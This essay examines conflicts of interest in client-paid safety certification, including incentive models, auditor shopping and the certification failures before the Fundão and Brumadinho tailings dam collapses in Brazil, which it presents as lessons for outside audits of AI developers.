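# Conflicts of interest in safety certification and what they mean for AI audits

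## How client-paid safety certification works

Third-party certification is a formal statement by an outside body that something, such as a toaster, a food factory, a company's management system or a dam, meets a stated safety requirement. In most fields the company being certified chooses the certifier and pays its fee, an arrangement known as client-paid auditing or "auditee pays". The certifier's income then depends on the company it judges, while the people a wrong judgement would harm usually have no part in the contract. Two Brazilian mining dams showed how severe safety failures can be. Fundão, at Mariana, collapsed in 2015, and B1, at Brumadinho, collapsed in 2019, months after an outside firm had certified it as stable. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now use outside organisations to test their models, often on terms the companies themselves negotiate.

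### Testing, audit, certification and accreditation

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that two international standards bodies publish for the field, distinguishes between testing, auditing, certification and accreditation, terms that everyday speech uses loosely. Testing determines one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure; for example, a laboratory loads a beam until it breaks and records the force. An audit gathers information about an object and evaluates it against requirements fixed beforehand, whereas a test can simply report a measurement. In certification, a third party reviews the evidence, decides that the object fulfils the requirements, and issues a statement to that effect. In accreditation, an authoritative body attests that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent, but does not vouch for any particular object the certifier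 has approved.

In this vocabulary, a manufacturer that checks its own goods is a first party, and a buyer that checks a supplier is a second party. A third party is independent of the object's provider and has no interest in the object as a user. Independence means freedom from another organisation's control or authority, while impartiality means objectivity about the outcome, including freedom from conflicts of interest. A certifier can be independent, with its own owners, offices and managers, and still have a large stake in the outcome.

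*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that operates it. For example, an evaluator might count how often a model helps with a simulated cyberattack. An AI audit is an outside check of a developer's safety claims and practices against stated criteria, using non-public information.

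### From the rule-maker to the public

A government or private body first writes the requirement. *Regulation by Third-Party Verification* (McAllister, 2012) describes how certification then works in the European Union's emissions trading scheme, which at the time covered more than 11,000 industrial sites in thirty countries. Public authorities set the rules for reporting carbon dioxide and the procedures for accrediting verifiers. Each site's operator contracts with an accredited verifier and gives the verifier access to its data. The verifier judges whether the operator's annual report is free of material misstatement, with a threshold of 2% or 5% depending on the type of site, and the operator files that opinion with the regulator.

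The client pays the certifier and receives much of the information from the audit. McAllister notes that in many audit programmes the client gets a detailed report while outsiders learn only whether the client passed or failed. Yet certification is meant for those outsiders. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 4* (2016), an accreditation body's summary of the principles for certifying management systems, lists the clients' customers, governments, non-governmental organisations and consumers among those who need to trust the result. The summary also states that an audit cannot guarantee full conformity because it examines only samples, a caution that few certificates display.

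### Why companies came to pay

Users of safety information have sometimes paid for it themselves. Fire insurers first funded Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the American body whose mark appears on electrical goods, because they wanted to know which materials and appliances would burn. In 1895 UL's founder, the engineer William Henry Merrill, and a small staff completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000 (Lytton, 2014, *Competitive Third-Party Regulation*). By 1916 all of UL's income came from manufacturers' fees. Manufacturers had reason to pay because insurers made cover conditional on approved materials and local governments wrote UL's standards into building codes.

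Credit ratings moved in the same direction. John Moody began publishing judgements on the safety of bonds in 1909 and sold them to investors in manuals. In the early 1970s the rating agencies switched to charging the issuers of the bonds (Mercatus Center, *A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies*). By then American regulators had long forbidden banks to hold poorly rated bonds, so issuers needed good ratings to sell to banks. Charging users also has a weakness, known as the free-rider problem, because people who can learn a rating without paying will do so. In the model in Cole and Cooley's *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* (2023), payment by investors is efficient if it can overcome this problem and otherwise produces too few ratings. The problem is probably worse for safety certificates, because nobody can charge each villager living below a dam for learning that it is sound.

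Governments also had reason to favour the arrangement because they were short of inspectors. McAllister reports that the Food and Drug Administration inspected 115,000 of the 9.1 million food shipments that entered the United States in 2006, little more than 1%. Private verification moves the direct cost of inspection onto the companies. When Massachusetts planned a programme for cleaning up hazardous waste, officials estimated that it would need 519 staff without private professionals and 324 with them; a 2005 study found that it was running on 165. Governments still bear some of the cost because they have to audit the auditors, and McAllister's case for private verification depends on their doing that well.

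Private certifiers can also know more and act faster than government agencies. In an essay for The Regulatory Review, Lytton notes that each inspection earns a private certifier a fee but uses up part of an agency's budget, and that UL visits factories at least four times a year, far more often than most government programmes do. Private bodies also revise their standards routinely, while official rulemaking can take years. The essay also gives the standard counterexample, the Peanut Corporation of America, which a private auditor rated "superior" shortly before its products caused a salmonella outbreak that killed nine people. Lytton chose to study UL because it was reliable, so its record shows that client-paid certification can work, but not how often it does.

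### Threats to independence

Accountants have the most developed list of what can go wrong. The rulebook of ACCA (2025), a professional body for accountants, names five threats, and they carry over easily to engineers and other certifiers:

- Self-interest: a financial or other stake sways the auditor's judgement. A salesperson who receives a commission only if the audit is positive has such a stake, according to European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies.
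- Self-review: the auditor has to judge earlier work of its own, as when a firm designs a dam's drains and later certifies the dam.
- Familiarity: a long or close relationship makes the auditor too accepting, as when one engineer inspects the same site for fifteen years.
- Intimidation: pressure deters the auditor from acting objectively, as when a client threatens dismissal over a disputed calculation.
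- Advocacy: the auditor promotes the client's cause, for instance by lobbying for a law that the client wants.

Some conflicts of interest have simple remedies. Under the rule quoted in European Accreditation's *Question 33.1 Impartiality*, a certifier with ties to a client's consultant should wait at least two years after the consultancy ends before it certifies that client's management system.

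Payment by the client is harder to remove, and the profession acknowledges the risk. IAS lists it as a threat to impartiality. ACCA treats fees that a client negotiates and pays as a self-interest threat and possibly an intimidation threat, but notes that users of accounts generally accept the practice. The danger grows as a certifier becomes more dependent on a client, and Accredia (2020), Italy's accreditation body, singles out certifiers that work for a single client or one dominant one. Under ACCA's rules, if a listed company or similar client supplies more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two years running, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review its work before it signs. After five such years, it must normally give up the audit.

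ACCA also forbids audit fees that depend on the result. A century ago, UL had a similar rule and charged manufacturers the same whether a product passed or failed. Such rules remove the financial reward for a favourable result from the current contract, but the client can still hire someone else for the next one.

### When a false signature pays

A small model makes the incentive explicit. Suppose a certifier has found that a structure fails the requirement and must decide whether to sign anyway. Let G be the profit on the business that it keeps by signing and would lose by refusing. Let p be the chance that someone detects the false statement, and L the certifier's loss if that happens, through fines, damages, lost accreditation and departing clients. A certifier that cares only about money gains from signing falsely when

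G > p × L.

In an invented example, a certifier gains G = $2 million by signing falsely, faces a p = 5% chance of detection, and loses L = $20 million if caught. The expected loss is $1 million, so signing falsely leaves the certifier $1 million better off on average. If p rises to 20%, the expected loss becomes $4 million, and signing falsely leaves the certifier $2 million worse off on average. The break-even point is p = G/L, here 10%. If someone other than the client assigns the work and pays for it, and the client cannot take other business away, then G = 0 and any chance of detection makes honesty the better choice.

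Delay weakens the deterrent. McAllister, drawing on research into financial auditors, observes that the benefits of shirking are certain and immediate, while the drawbacks are uncertain and delayed. If the $20 million loss is ten years away and the certifier discounts the future at 10% a year, the loss is worth only about $7.7 million today. Even with p at 20%, the expected loss is then about $1.5 million, and signing is profitable again. This matters for dams because one with too little safety margin can stand for years. Defenders of client payment respond that L is very large because a certifier's business depends on its reputation. McAllister finds little support for this in the financial industry, where auditors compromised themselves despite the risk to their reputations. L also includes only the certifier's own loss, which can be a small fraction of the harm to everyone else, and a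 small firm cannot lose more than it owns.

The model leaves out unconscious bias. In the accounting research that McAllister reviews, bias is more likely when standards are ambiguous, when auditors are attached to a paying client, and when they approve someone else's figures instead of working out their own. A biased auditor believes the certification is truthful and so never compares G with p × L, which means heavier fines may do little. The model also leaves out professional pride, which encourages honest certification. UL's early staff accepted lower pay than comparable jobs offered, and many in their trade called themselves "anti-combustion missionaries".

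### The arithmetic of auditor shopping

Auditor shopping means replacing or adding auditors until one gives the wanted result. It can work even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each of n auditors, judging independently, wrongly passes an unsafe object with chance q. All n reject it with chance (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one passes it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each auditor independently has a q = 0.2 chance of passing an unsafe object, a client who hires two auditors has a 36% chance of getting at least one pass, and a client who hires four has a 59% chance. This works only if the client can show the favourable report and withhold the others. If a regulator saw all four reports and required every auditor to pass the object, an unsafe one would get through with probability 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

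Real auditors are not independent in this sense, because they often rely on the same measurements and so make the same errors. That makes extra opinions less useful to a client shopping for a favorable one. But clients seldom choose auditors at random. A client can go straight to a firm with a reputation for leniency, and a new auditor who knows why the last one left can infer which answer the client wants.

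### Tailings dams, liquefaction and the factor of safety

A mine grinds ore to a powder, extracts the metal and pumps away the remaining slurry of rock particles and water. This waste is called tailings, and the embankment that holds it back is called a tailings dam. The dam usually grows for years because the mine keeps producing waste.

In the upstream method, builders begin with a low starter dam of earth or rock, and the mine discharges slurry behind it. The coarser sand settles near the dam and forms a beach, while the finer, wetter material flows further back. Builders then place a new dyke partly on that beach, set back towards the stored tailings, and repeat this as the level rises. The method is cheap because it needs little extra material, but the upper dykes stand on the tailings themselves, so the dam's stability depends on how dense and well drained the tailings are. In the downstream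 method, each raise extends outwards over prepared ground, which takes far more fill.

Sand resists sliding mainly through friction, and friction depends on how hard the grains press together. Water in the gaps between them carries part of the load. Leaving aside any natural cementing, engineers write the strength as

s = (σ − u) × tan φ,

where σ is the pressure from the weight above, u the water pressure and φ the friction angle of the material. When loose grains shift, they tend to settle closer together. If water fills the gaps and cannot escape in time, u jumps, the grains lose their grip on each other, and the mass can flow like a liquid. That sudden loss of strength is liquefaction. Earthquakes can set it off, but so can a rising water level, added weight or slow movement inside the dam. Both Fundão and B1 failed this way.

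The factor of safety is the strength available in a dam divided by the stress acting on it. At 1.0, the dam is about to fail. The hard part is deciding which strength to use in the numerator. On a potential sliding surface, for example, σ might be 300 kilopascals (kPa, a unit of pressure), u might be 100 kPa, φ might be 35 degrees, and the stress pushing the slope outwards might be 90 kPa.

| Condition | What it assumes | Strength | Factor of safety |
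|---|---|---|---|
| Drained | Change is slow enough for water to escape | 140 kPa | 1.56 |
| Peak undrained | Water stays trapped; this is the most the material can resist before it gives way | 100 kPa (assumed test result) | 1.11 |
| Residual | The loose structure has collapsed and u has risen to 250 kPa | 35 kPa | 0.39 |

All three rows describe the same hypothetical dam on the same day. The residual figure means that the slope would fail if liquefaction began. Two engineers could report 1.56 and 1.11, both having calculated correctly, and disagree only about whether a rapid trigger is plausible. If the required minimum lies between those figures, whether the dam passes depends on which condition the engineer chooses, and that engineer may be working for a client who needs a pass.

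## The Fundão dam at Mariana

Samarco, a Brazilian company that makes iron ore pellets for the steel industry, owned and operated the Fundão dam in Mariana, a municipality in the state of Minas Gerais. Two large mining companies, Vale and BHP, each owned half of Samarco and together filled every seat on its board. At about 3.45 pm on 5 November 2015, the dam collapsed and released more than 40 million cubic metres of liquefied tailings. The flow killed 19 people and destroyed Bento Rodrigues, the village immediately below the dam. It then ran down the River Doce for more than 600 kilometres and reached the Atlantic fifteen days later. The estimated cost of repair and compensation exceeds $30 billion.

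Engineers from outside Samarco had examined the dam repeatedly over the previous seven years. Their reports became evidence in London, where more than 600,000 Brazilian people, businesses and public bodies sued BHP. The trial judgment, *Município De Mariana v BHP Group (UK) Limited & Anor* (O'Farrell, 2025), sets out what the engineers saw, advised and signed.

### How the dam came to liquefy

In *Report on the Immediate Causes of the Failure of the Fundão Dam*, a panel of geotechnical engineers explained the physical failure (Morgenstern, Vick and colleagues, 2016). The companies concerned had commissioned this inquiry too. According to BHP (2016), Vale, Samarco and BHP's Brazilian subsidiary jointly hired a law firm, which retained the panel. The panel did not assign liability or fault, according to the news article *Why Samarco tailings dam failed*. Neither side in the London case challenged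 its main findings, although BHP disputed some of its data and assumptions.

The finest of the mine's tailings, known as slimes, hold water and stay weak. The engineer Pimenta de Ávila designed the dam to hold back the slimes with a thick body of drained sand. Drains at the base would stop water from building up in the sand, and a beach at least 200 metres wide would keep the slimes away from the dam's face. Unsaturated sand does not liquefy, so the panel considered the original design robust.

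The drainage failed first, in April 2009, soon after large-scale filling began, when water carrying fine particles broke out of the downstream slope. Investigators found serious construction flaws in the foundation drain, including a section of the outlet that the builders had never completed. Samarco sealed the drains and replaced them with a "blanket" of gravel higher up. The 15 to 20 metres of tailings below the blanket stayed undrained. As the dam rose in its V-shaped valley, it grew wider than the blanket, and more of the sand became saturated.

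In July 2010 Samarco discovered structural defects in the concrete galleries that carried surface water out beneath the dam. While trying to repair them, it sent water and slimes through an overflow channel into the area meant for sand. In 2011 and 2012 the beach at times shrank to 60 metres. By October 2012 one gallery could bear no more weight at the left abutment, the end of the dam where it meets the valley side, so Samarco moved the crest there back by up to 150 metres, probably on top of slimes. It made only a preliminary sketch of this change, known as the Setback, and no design.

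Samarco kept raising the dam, which was about 110 metres high by November 2015. The added weight squeezed the buried slimes sideways. As they spread, the sand above them lost the sideways pressure that held its grains together. The loose, waterlogged sand turned to liquid within seconds. Three small earthquakes had shaken the site about an hour and a half earlier. The panel thought the earthquakes had probably hastened an already well-advanced failure, but the geotechnical experts on both sides in London agreed that they played no significant role.

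### What the outside engineers advised

Pimenta de Ávila, who designed the dam, signed its statements of stability in 2008, 2009 and 2010. He was vouching for his own design, a clear case of the self-review threat. Even so, in May 2012 he advised Samarco to add drains at the abutments and maintain the 200-metre beach. He also advised it to test the tailings, because he had never received the test results that his original design called for. Samarco did not consult him about the Setback.

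On 27 August 2014 long cracks opened at the Setback and water welled up at the foot of the dam. The next day Samarco piled a supporting bank of fill, called a berm, against the slope. Pimenta de Ávila inspected the site a week later, concluded that the structural part of the dam had begun to slip, and told Samarco to consider liquefaction. In December a Samarco engineer sent him calculations showing that the berm would not be enough if the tailings lost their peak strength. He replied that the factor of safety should be above 1.5 at peak undrained strength and above 1.1 after liquefaction. Of the undrained analyses produced at the trial, none of those made between his reply and the collapse met these targets.

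Other consultants had raised the subject years earlier. In December 2009 the engineering firm AMEC advised Samarco to re-evaluate the altered design and determine how susceptible the tailings were to liquefaction. Andrew Robertson, who audited the dams first for BHP and later for Samarco, reported in November 2010 that they had the highest risk profile of any comparable mining operation he knew. In a May 2013 email he wrote that Samarco had "pushed the dams to limits of operating tolerances" beyond what he considered appropriate. Two members of BHP's audit team received the email, but O'Farrell found that no one acted on it.

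After the 2009 leak, Samarco also created a standing panel of consultants, the Independent Tailings Review Board. From April 2011 the consultants reported directly to Samarco's directors, but they depended on Samarco for documents and meeting dates. In October 2012 they asked for information about the Setback. The two members who had wanted it missed the next meeting, and nobody pursued the request. Robertson, one of the two, blamed Samarco's habit of changing meeting dates at short notice.

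The consultants' advice still became more urgent. In January 2014 they warned that the blanket drain was not controlling the water level at the left abutment, and they asked Samarco to fill the Setback faster. In November 2014, after the cracking, they called the filling a priority and advised that the displaced slope should be no more than 20 metres high. By 2015 it was 40 metres high, and the Setback was still there when the dam failed. Samarco had delayed filling it to build another drain, which the consultants had also recommended. In June 2015 a BHP project manager wrote that the review board was no longer effective and that only one member had attended its latest inspection.

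### The stability declarations

Three firms in turn declared the dam stable. Geoestável, an engineering consultancy, did so in 2011 and 2012, after Pimenta de Ávila. Geoestável wrote in its 2012 safety report that it could not guarantee the required safety factor for one slope of a rear dike, because it did not know how strong the slimes beneath were, but it still signed the declaration. Two months later it presented its own design for a buttress at Fundão to Samarco's review board.

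VogBR, another engineering consultancy that Samarco had hired, signed the declarations of 2013, 2014 and 2015. The first was conditional on Samarco carrying out an action plan. VogBR issued the second on 4 September 2014, after the cracking in August, but based it on a July inspection in which bad weather had kept its team from examining the crest and upper slopes closely. The third, issued on 28 August 2015, described the dam's condition as of 2 July. VogBR dated the supporting technical report 3 November 2015, two days before the collapse.

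Antonio Gens, the claimants' geotechnical expert, later calculated what an undrained analysis would have shown. He used data that were available, or easy to obtain, at the time. BHP did not challenge his analysis or offer another.

| Period | Factor of safety in VogBR's reports (drained) | Gens, peak undrained | Gens, residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | 2.09 | not calculated | not calculated |
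| August 2014, at the cracking | none | 1.02 | 0.38 |
| September 2014, with the berm | 2.24 | 1.36 | 0.51 |
| November 2015 | 1.68 | 1.20 | 0.38 |

The choice between drained and undrained strength explains only part of the gap. VogBR tested a sliding surface that ran through the foundation, while Gens tested the slope at the Setback. VogBR also assumed that the blanket drain worked and that sands and slimes were still separate. Its 2015 report left out the August 2014 cracking and the readings from piezometers (instruments that measure water pressure in the ground) that Samarco had installed at the Setback. O'Farrell did not say whether Samarco withheld those readings or VogBR overlooked them. VogBR, the outside auditor, took the central number, 1.68, from an analysis that Samarco itself had prepared.

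In VogBR's favour, its figures met the only minimum set by the Brazilian standard then in force, which was 1.5 for drained conditions. The standard left the undrained minimum to the designer. But international guidance already recommended undrained strength for loose, saturated tailings, and the dam's designer had set an undrained target by December 2014.

### The criminal case and the claim in London

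Brazilian federal prosecutors charged VogBR and the engineer who signed its declaration with presenting a misleading report on the dam's stability. In November 2024 a federal court acquitted them and the other defendants, including Samarco, Vale and BHP, and the prosecutors appealed. The claimants in London maintained that some of the Brazilian criminal proceedings were still open.

The London court had to decide whether BHP was liable under Brazilian civil law. BHP argued that Samarco's own staff and specialist advisers were responsible for the dam, and that BHP's audits only gave Samarco's managers an independent view of their controls. It also argued that nobody could have foreseen the collapse, because few engineers recognised that slimes spreading sideways could trigger liquefaction. BHP said that the outside engineers had made recommendations but none had told Samarco to stop operating,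 and that there were certificates of stability up to the day of the collapse.

In her judgment of 14 November 2025, O'Farrell found BHP liable for negligence and also as a polluter, a liability that requires no fault under Brazilian law. She accepted that an ordinary engineer would not have known the particular trigger. But engineers could see that loose, saturated sand could liquefy without identifying a trigger, and standard methods existed for checking this. BHP's expert, Allen Marr, conceded under cross-examination that a prudent engineer would have ensured a proper liquefaction study after the August 2014 cracking. O'Farrell concluded that by August 2014 BHP knew, or should have known, that the drainage was inadequate, the slope was unstable and no credible stability analysis existed.

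O'Farrell also held that BHP could not rely on VogBR's certificates, because the underlying reports had obvious defects, above all the use of drained strength for tailings that were visibly saturated. On this reasoning, an owner with access to other engineers' warnings could not rely on the one favourable document. VogBR was not a party to the case and nobody from the firm gave evidence, so she criticised its reports without hearing its side.

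The claimants seek about £36 billion, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Mariana Dam Collapse Group Action* (2025). On 6 May 2026 two Court of Appeal judges refused BHP permission to appeal against the liability judgment, as the barristers' chambers One Essex Court reported in *Court of Appeal refuses BHP permission to appeal the Stage 1 liability* (2026). The damages trial is due to begin in April 2027. Vale and BHP have agreed to share any liability.

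### How much did conflicts of interest matter?

O'Farrell made no finding that VogBR adjusted its conclusions to please Samarco, and her account of VogBR's reports includes no request from Samarco for a favourable result. The evidence of a conflict is circumstantial. VogBR advised Samarco on drainage in 2013 and worked on plans to raise the dam from its permitted elevation of 920 metres to 940. Declaring the existing dam unsafe would have put that project in doubt. In July 2014 the review board noted that another design firm, DAM, had calculated a factor of safety of 1.42 for the planned raise, while VogBR's results always exceeded 1.5. The future work belongs in G, the business a certifier keeps by signing, but its value is unknown without figures for VogBR's fees.

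Samarco's move to VogBR the year after Geoestável recorded its doubts about the slimes could also suggest auditor shopping. There is a more ordinary explanation. Robertson wrote in 2013 that Samarco had enlarged its own engineering department and begun using a mix of consultants, often poorly coordinated. He regretted the loss of continuity but did not accuse Samarco of looking for lenient firms.

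Commercial pressure on the owners is easier to document. In April 2011 Samarco's board approved a 38.6% increase in pellet production, and from about March 2014 the expansion sent much more waste to the dam. BHP's 2013 internal audit of Samarco is the plainest case of a rating decided on something other than safety. The lead auditor and an external engineer, Vinod Garga, thought the condition of the facilities required "significant improvement", which meant a red rating, but the final report gave an amber one. When a senior manager asked why, a colleague replied that they did not want to distract Samarco's management from dealing with a recent death that could affect the expansion. According to one of BHP's own witnesses, a red rating would have drawn more scrutiny from senior levels of the company.

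Missing data misled Garga in the same audit. He noticed that nobody had assessed the liquefaction potential of the saturated slimes beneath the dam, but he did not consider the omission critical because he believed that a 200-metre beach kept the slimes at a distance and that the tailings were unsaturated. Both beliefs were wrong. Samarco's own risk reviews had listed a liquefaction study as necessary since August 2012 and still described it as in its "initial phase" in July 2015. BHP's project manager had repeatedly marked these reviews as a pass.

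The scope of the assessments also affected what they found. Before the collapse, Samarco had commissioned VogBR to analyse test data for the 940-metre raise. VogBR delivered the analysis in January 2016 and concluded that all the sandy tailings should be treated as susceptible to liquefaction. This is less impressive because the dam had already liquefied by then, but VogBR based the conclusion on tests carried out before the failure. The analysis addressed liquefaction, whereas three annual declarations had relied on drained strength and had not identified the problem.

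AMEC, Robertson, Pimenta de Ávila and the review board all gave Samarco unwelcome advice even though it was paying them. But they gave it in private reports, and Samarco could postpone acting on them while still obtaining the declaration it needed each year. The environmental licensing agency could not have caught the problem, because it had no expertise in dam safety. An auditor chosen by someone other than Samarco might have insisted on an undrained analysis in 2014. To prevent the collapse, that auditor would also have needed the piezometer readings from the Setback and the power to stop Samarco from raising the dam.

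## How Brumadinho's dam was certified as stable

Vale, a co-owner of Samarco, also owned the Córrego do Feijão iron ore mine near Brumadinho, in the same state as Fundão. One of the mine's tailings dams was B1. On 13 June and 26 September 2018, the Brazilian unit of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, signed declarations that B1 was stable. The dam collapsed on 25 January 2019. The evidence that a conflict of interest affected the certificates is circumstantial at Fundão, but at B1 investigators seized emails in which TÜV SÜD's engineers wrote that the dam would not pass and discussed the pressure they expected from Vale.

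Two official accounts cover the audits in detail, and neither is a court judgment. In April 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2022) sued Vale, whose shares trade in New York, alleging that since 2016 the company had manipulated safety audits and obtained fraudulent stability certificates. The complaint does not name the engineering firms. Claims Journal's *Brazilian Miner Vale to Pay $56 Million* (2023) reports that Vale settled without admitting or denying the charges.

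The other account comes from Brazil's federal comptroller, the Controladoria-Geral da União, which investigated both companies under the country's anti-corruption law and does name them. Its *Relatório Final* on TÜV SÜD and its *Relatório Final* on Vale both conclude that the 2018 declarations were fraudulent. The officials acknowledged that much of their evidence was indirect and that they were weighing plausibility as well as proof. They also accepted some of Vale's arguments and dropped the related charges.

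### A dam with poor records

B1 was an upstream dam, so its upper dykes stood on tailings. Vale had stopped adding waste about three years before the collapse, but the tailings were still wet, and streams and springs fed water into the reservoir area. Records of drainage problems went back to at least 1995, according to an investigation committee that Vale set up after the collapse and that the comptroller quotes. Engineering firms had reported low factors of safety in 1995, when another company owned the mine, and in 2003. The 2003 auditor advised Vale to analyse whether the dam could liquefy without an earthquake and noted how little anyone knew about the foundation, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Vale knew Brazil dam was unstable more than a decade before collapse*.

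Emerman (2019) reports in *English-Language Summary of the Last Safety Audit of the Failed Dam* that nobody had studied the ground before building began. The starter dam and the first dyke above it had no internal drainage. For some later dykes, there were no records of whether the builders had installed drains or followed the design. Because the water level was high and the drainage uncertain, the safety of B1 depended heavily on how strong the saturated tailings would be if the water in them could not escape.

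### How the 2016 audit reached 1.3

Engineers often express the undrained strength of tailings as a ratio, r, between that strength and the vertical pressure pressing the grains together:

undrained strength = r × (σ − u).

At a depth where σ − u is 300 kPa, a ratio r of 0.24 gives a strength of 72 kPa, and a ratio of 0.36 gives 108 kPa. A small change in r can therefore determine whether a dam passes.

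According to the SEC's complaint, a specialist's field data for B1 gave a strength ratio of 0.24 for the saturated tailings and a factor of safety of about 1.04, barely above the point of failure. The 2016 audit then added laboratory data that the specialist had rejected, which raised the ratio to 0.36 and the factor of safety to 1.3, the figure that engineers commonly treat as the minimum for peak undrained strength. Although the assumed strength of the tailings rose by half, the factor of safety rose by only a quarter, presumably because part of the dam's resistance came from drier material that the ratio did not affect.

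Engineers routinely combine field and laboratory tests, but loose tailings tend to compact during sampling and transport, so a sample can test stronger in the laboratory than the material left in the dam. In its own defence, Vale later told the comptroller that TÜV SÜD's 2018 study was more reliable because it relied only on field tests, the method that Brazil's mining regulator preferred. If Vale was right, the laboratory data made the 2016 result less reliable.

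### The second auditor and the expert panel

A second auditor questioned the 2016 strength figure. The SEC alleges that Vale told this firm to delete its recommendation and did not show it studies that contradicted the earlier result. An auditor who has not seen such studies can repeat a wrong number in good faith. The complaint does not name the firm, but the comptroller identifies Tractebel, an engineering company, as responsible for B1's audits between September 2017 and March 2018. TÜV SÜD claimed in its defence that Tractebel had just copied earlier results.

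A panel of Brazilian and foreign specialists also advised Vale on dams and other large earth structures. In November 2017 the panel recommended that Vale adopt procedures to avoid conflicts of interest in its external audits. This was seven months before TÜV SÜD signed its first declaration for B1, so Vale must have known about the problem.

The panel was poorly placed to press the point or check the calculations itself. Vale had more than 150 dams, and the panel met once or twice a year to hear presentations on subjects Vale's staff had chosen. Paulo César Abrão, a panel member, testified that presentations lasted half an hour to an hour. Another member, Fernando Schnaid, said that the panel had made only general observations about B1 and that he had never had the opportunity to analyse it. Abrão had also designed the dam's ninth and tenth raises, so he faced something close to the self-review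 threat whenever the panel discussed B1.

### Two more firms and a result of 1.06

Two more firms, one of them TÜV SÜD's Brazilian unit, then studied the dam and found a factor of safety of 1.06, close to the specialist's original figure. The SEC alleges that the other firm refused to revise its result and was removed by Vale.

TÜV SÜD had been working with Potamos, a Brazilian engineering firm, in a consortium that calculated how likely a dam failure was and what it would cost Vale. Vale later chose TÜV SÜD over Potamos and also replaced Tractebel with TÜV SÜD. The Controladoria-Geral da União treats both decisions as evidence that Vale was looking for a favourable declaration. TÜV SÜD, however, said that the consortium had finished its work, that Vale considered Potamos's next offer too expensive, and that Potamos had agreed to the new arrangement. Vale said that it and Tractebel had decided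 together on the handover to TÜV SÜD.

The BBC's 2019 investigation *Brazil dam* reported that two companies had refused to approve the dam and been dismissed. That does not quite fit Potamos because, as Vale pointed out, its contract was to calculate risk, not to issue a stability declaration. But Potamos's findings could still be inconvenient, because an auditor that later reported a safety factor of 1.3 would have had to explain why Potamos had not.

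Vale also tried to change how the strength ratio was calculated. Its expert panel had advised against the method used by another consultancy, Geoconsultoria, and Potamos and TÜV SÜD were using the one the panel recommended. Vale's investigation committee found that the company still sought a "counter-argument" from Geoconsultoria in favour of its method. According to the committee, the purpose was to raise B1's factor of safety before the next declaration was due in June 2018.

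### "We cannot sign"

On 13 May 2018, Makoto Namba, the TÜV SÜD engineer who later signed the declarations, wrote to his colleague Arsênio Negro Jr. about the liquefaction study. The study was nearly finished, and everything suggested that the dam would not pass, because the safety factor for its tallest section would be below the minimum of 1.3. Strictly speaking, he wrote, "we cannot sign" the stability declaration. Refusing to sign would immediately halt all activity at the mine.

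Namba also described a telephone call from a coordinator at Vale who asked how the study was going. On hearing that B1 might not pass, the coordinator promised every effort to raise the factor of safety by lowering the water level and digging out tailings. Namba noted that these measures would need at least two or three years to work. The coordinator also said that another dam, Forquilha III, was not passing either, and that VogBR, the firm that had signed Fundão's last three declarations, was going to sign for it on the basis of similar promises. Namba's account of VogBR, a competitor, is second-hand, but it shows what Vale's coordinator wanted TÜV SÜD to believe about how other auditors behaved.

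The comptroller, which reproduces the email, concludes from the dates that no investment could have strengthened B1 before June, so a positive declaration required a change in either the calculation or the standard it had to meet.

Vinicius Wedekin, another TÜV SÜD employee, wrote on 14 May that the engineers responsible for the analysis should give their opinion first, because only they could judge how much slack it contained. Potamos and people at "the Corporation", the staff's name for the wider TÜV SÜD group, would give theirs later. He warned that preliminary results might frighten people needlessly. On 15 May an employee wrote that the results "leave us in a very vulnerable position", in the BBC's translation.

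Wedekin also objected to reviewing the work of TÜV SÜD's own consortium partner. He asked what that would do to the credibility of the results, and whether Vale would bring in another firm every time the dam did not pass, "until it gets a result that benefits it". This is a clear description of auditor shopping from someone inside the firm that got the work. TÜV SÜD maintained that the messages record a technical discussion about Vale's internal target of 1.3.

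### From 1.3 to 1.05

TÜV SÜD's final calculation gave a factor of safety of 1.09 at peak undrained strength. The Controladoria-Geral da União accepted that the firm had used more conservative assumptions than earlier auditors. The dispute is about the firm's decision to declare the dam stable on the ground that 1.09 was above a minimum of 1.05.

No Brazilian rule prevented this outright. As at Fundão, the national standard left the undrained minimum to the engineer, and the comptroller conceded as much. A federal police report argued that the engineer's freedom was nevertheless limited by good practice. Several witnesses described that practice in similar terms:

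- Scott Olson, a foreign member of Vale's expert panel, gave the usual minimums at the time as 1.5 for drained strength, 1.3 for undrained strength and 1.1 after liquefaction.
- Ana Yoda, who had been responsible for Tractebel's audits of B1, said that 1.3 was only a number, but that anyone who changed it needed very solid grounds.
- Schnaid considered 1.3 too low and would have required 1.5.

Vale submitted an opinion from engineering professors in Rio de Janeiro, who argued that international practice does not set a fixed minimum either. That would support using judgement, but it does not explain why TÜV SÜD chose a minimum of 1.05 for this dam. Vale's own investigation committee found that the firm had not applied the same criterion in its periodic reviews of Vale's other dams at the time. Rodrigo Barbosa, an engineer at Potamos, told police that he had searched for a precedent for 1.05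 and found none. Barbosa said that when he phoned to complain, Namba replied that he had needed to lower the figure for the dam to pass. This is Barbosa's account of the call. Namba exercised his right to silence at the comptroller's hearings on Vale, though he answered questions in writing.

TÜV SÜD cited Leshchinsky and Ambauen (2015), *Limit Equilibrium and Limit Analysis*, for scientific support. The paper uses a set of benchmark problems to compare two ways of calculating the stability of a slope. In the traditional limit equilibrium method, an engineer assumes a surface along which the slope might slide and calculates whether the forces on the mass above it balance. In the newer method, numerical limit analysis, a computer searches for the way the slope would fail. The two methods can produce slightly different factors of safety for the same slope and material strengths.

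TÜV SÜD's audit report noted that the traditional method sometimes gave results above the exact answer and sometimes below it. The report then stated that a factor of safety above 1.05 "covers a possible error involved in the calculation method used" (Emerman's translation). This 5% margin allows for imprecision in the method, but not for errors in the strength or water level used in the calculation, which were the main uncertainties at B1.

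The paper did not recommend 1.05, or any other value, as a minimum for a dam. Maria Regina Moretti, a geologist who gave evidence to the police, said this after reading it. She added that TÜV SÜD had used the traditional method for all its calculations and should have compared the results with the traditional minimums. Vale's committee also found that the paper was "not intended to establish minimum factors of safety", in the translation used by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Der Dammbruch von Brumadinho*. According to an earlier comptroller's memorandum, Leshchinsky himself denied that his work supported the firm's conclusion.

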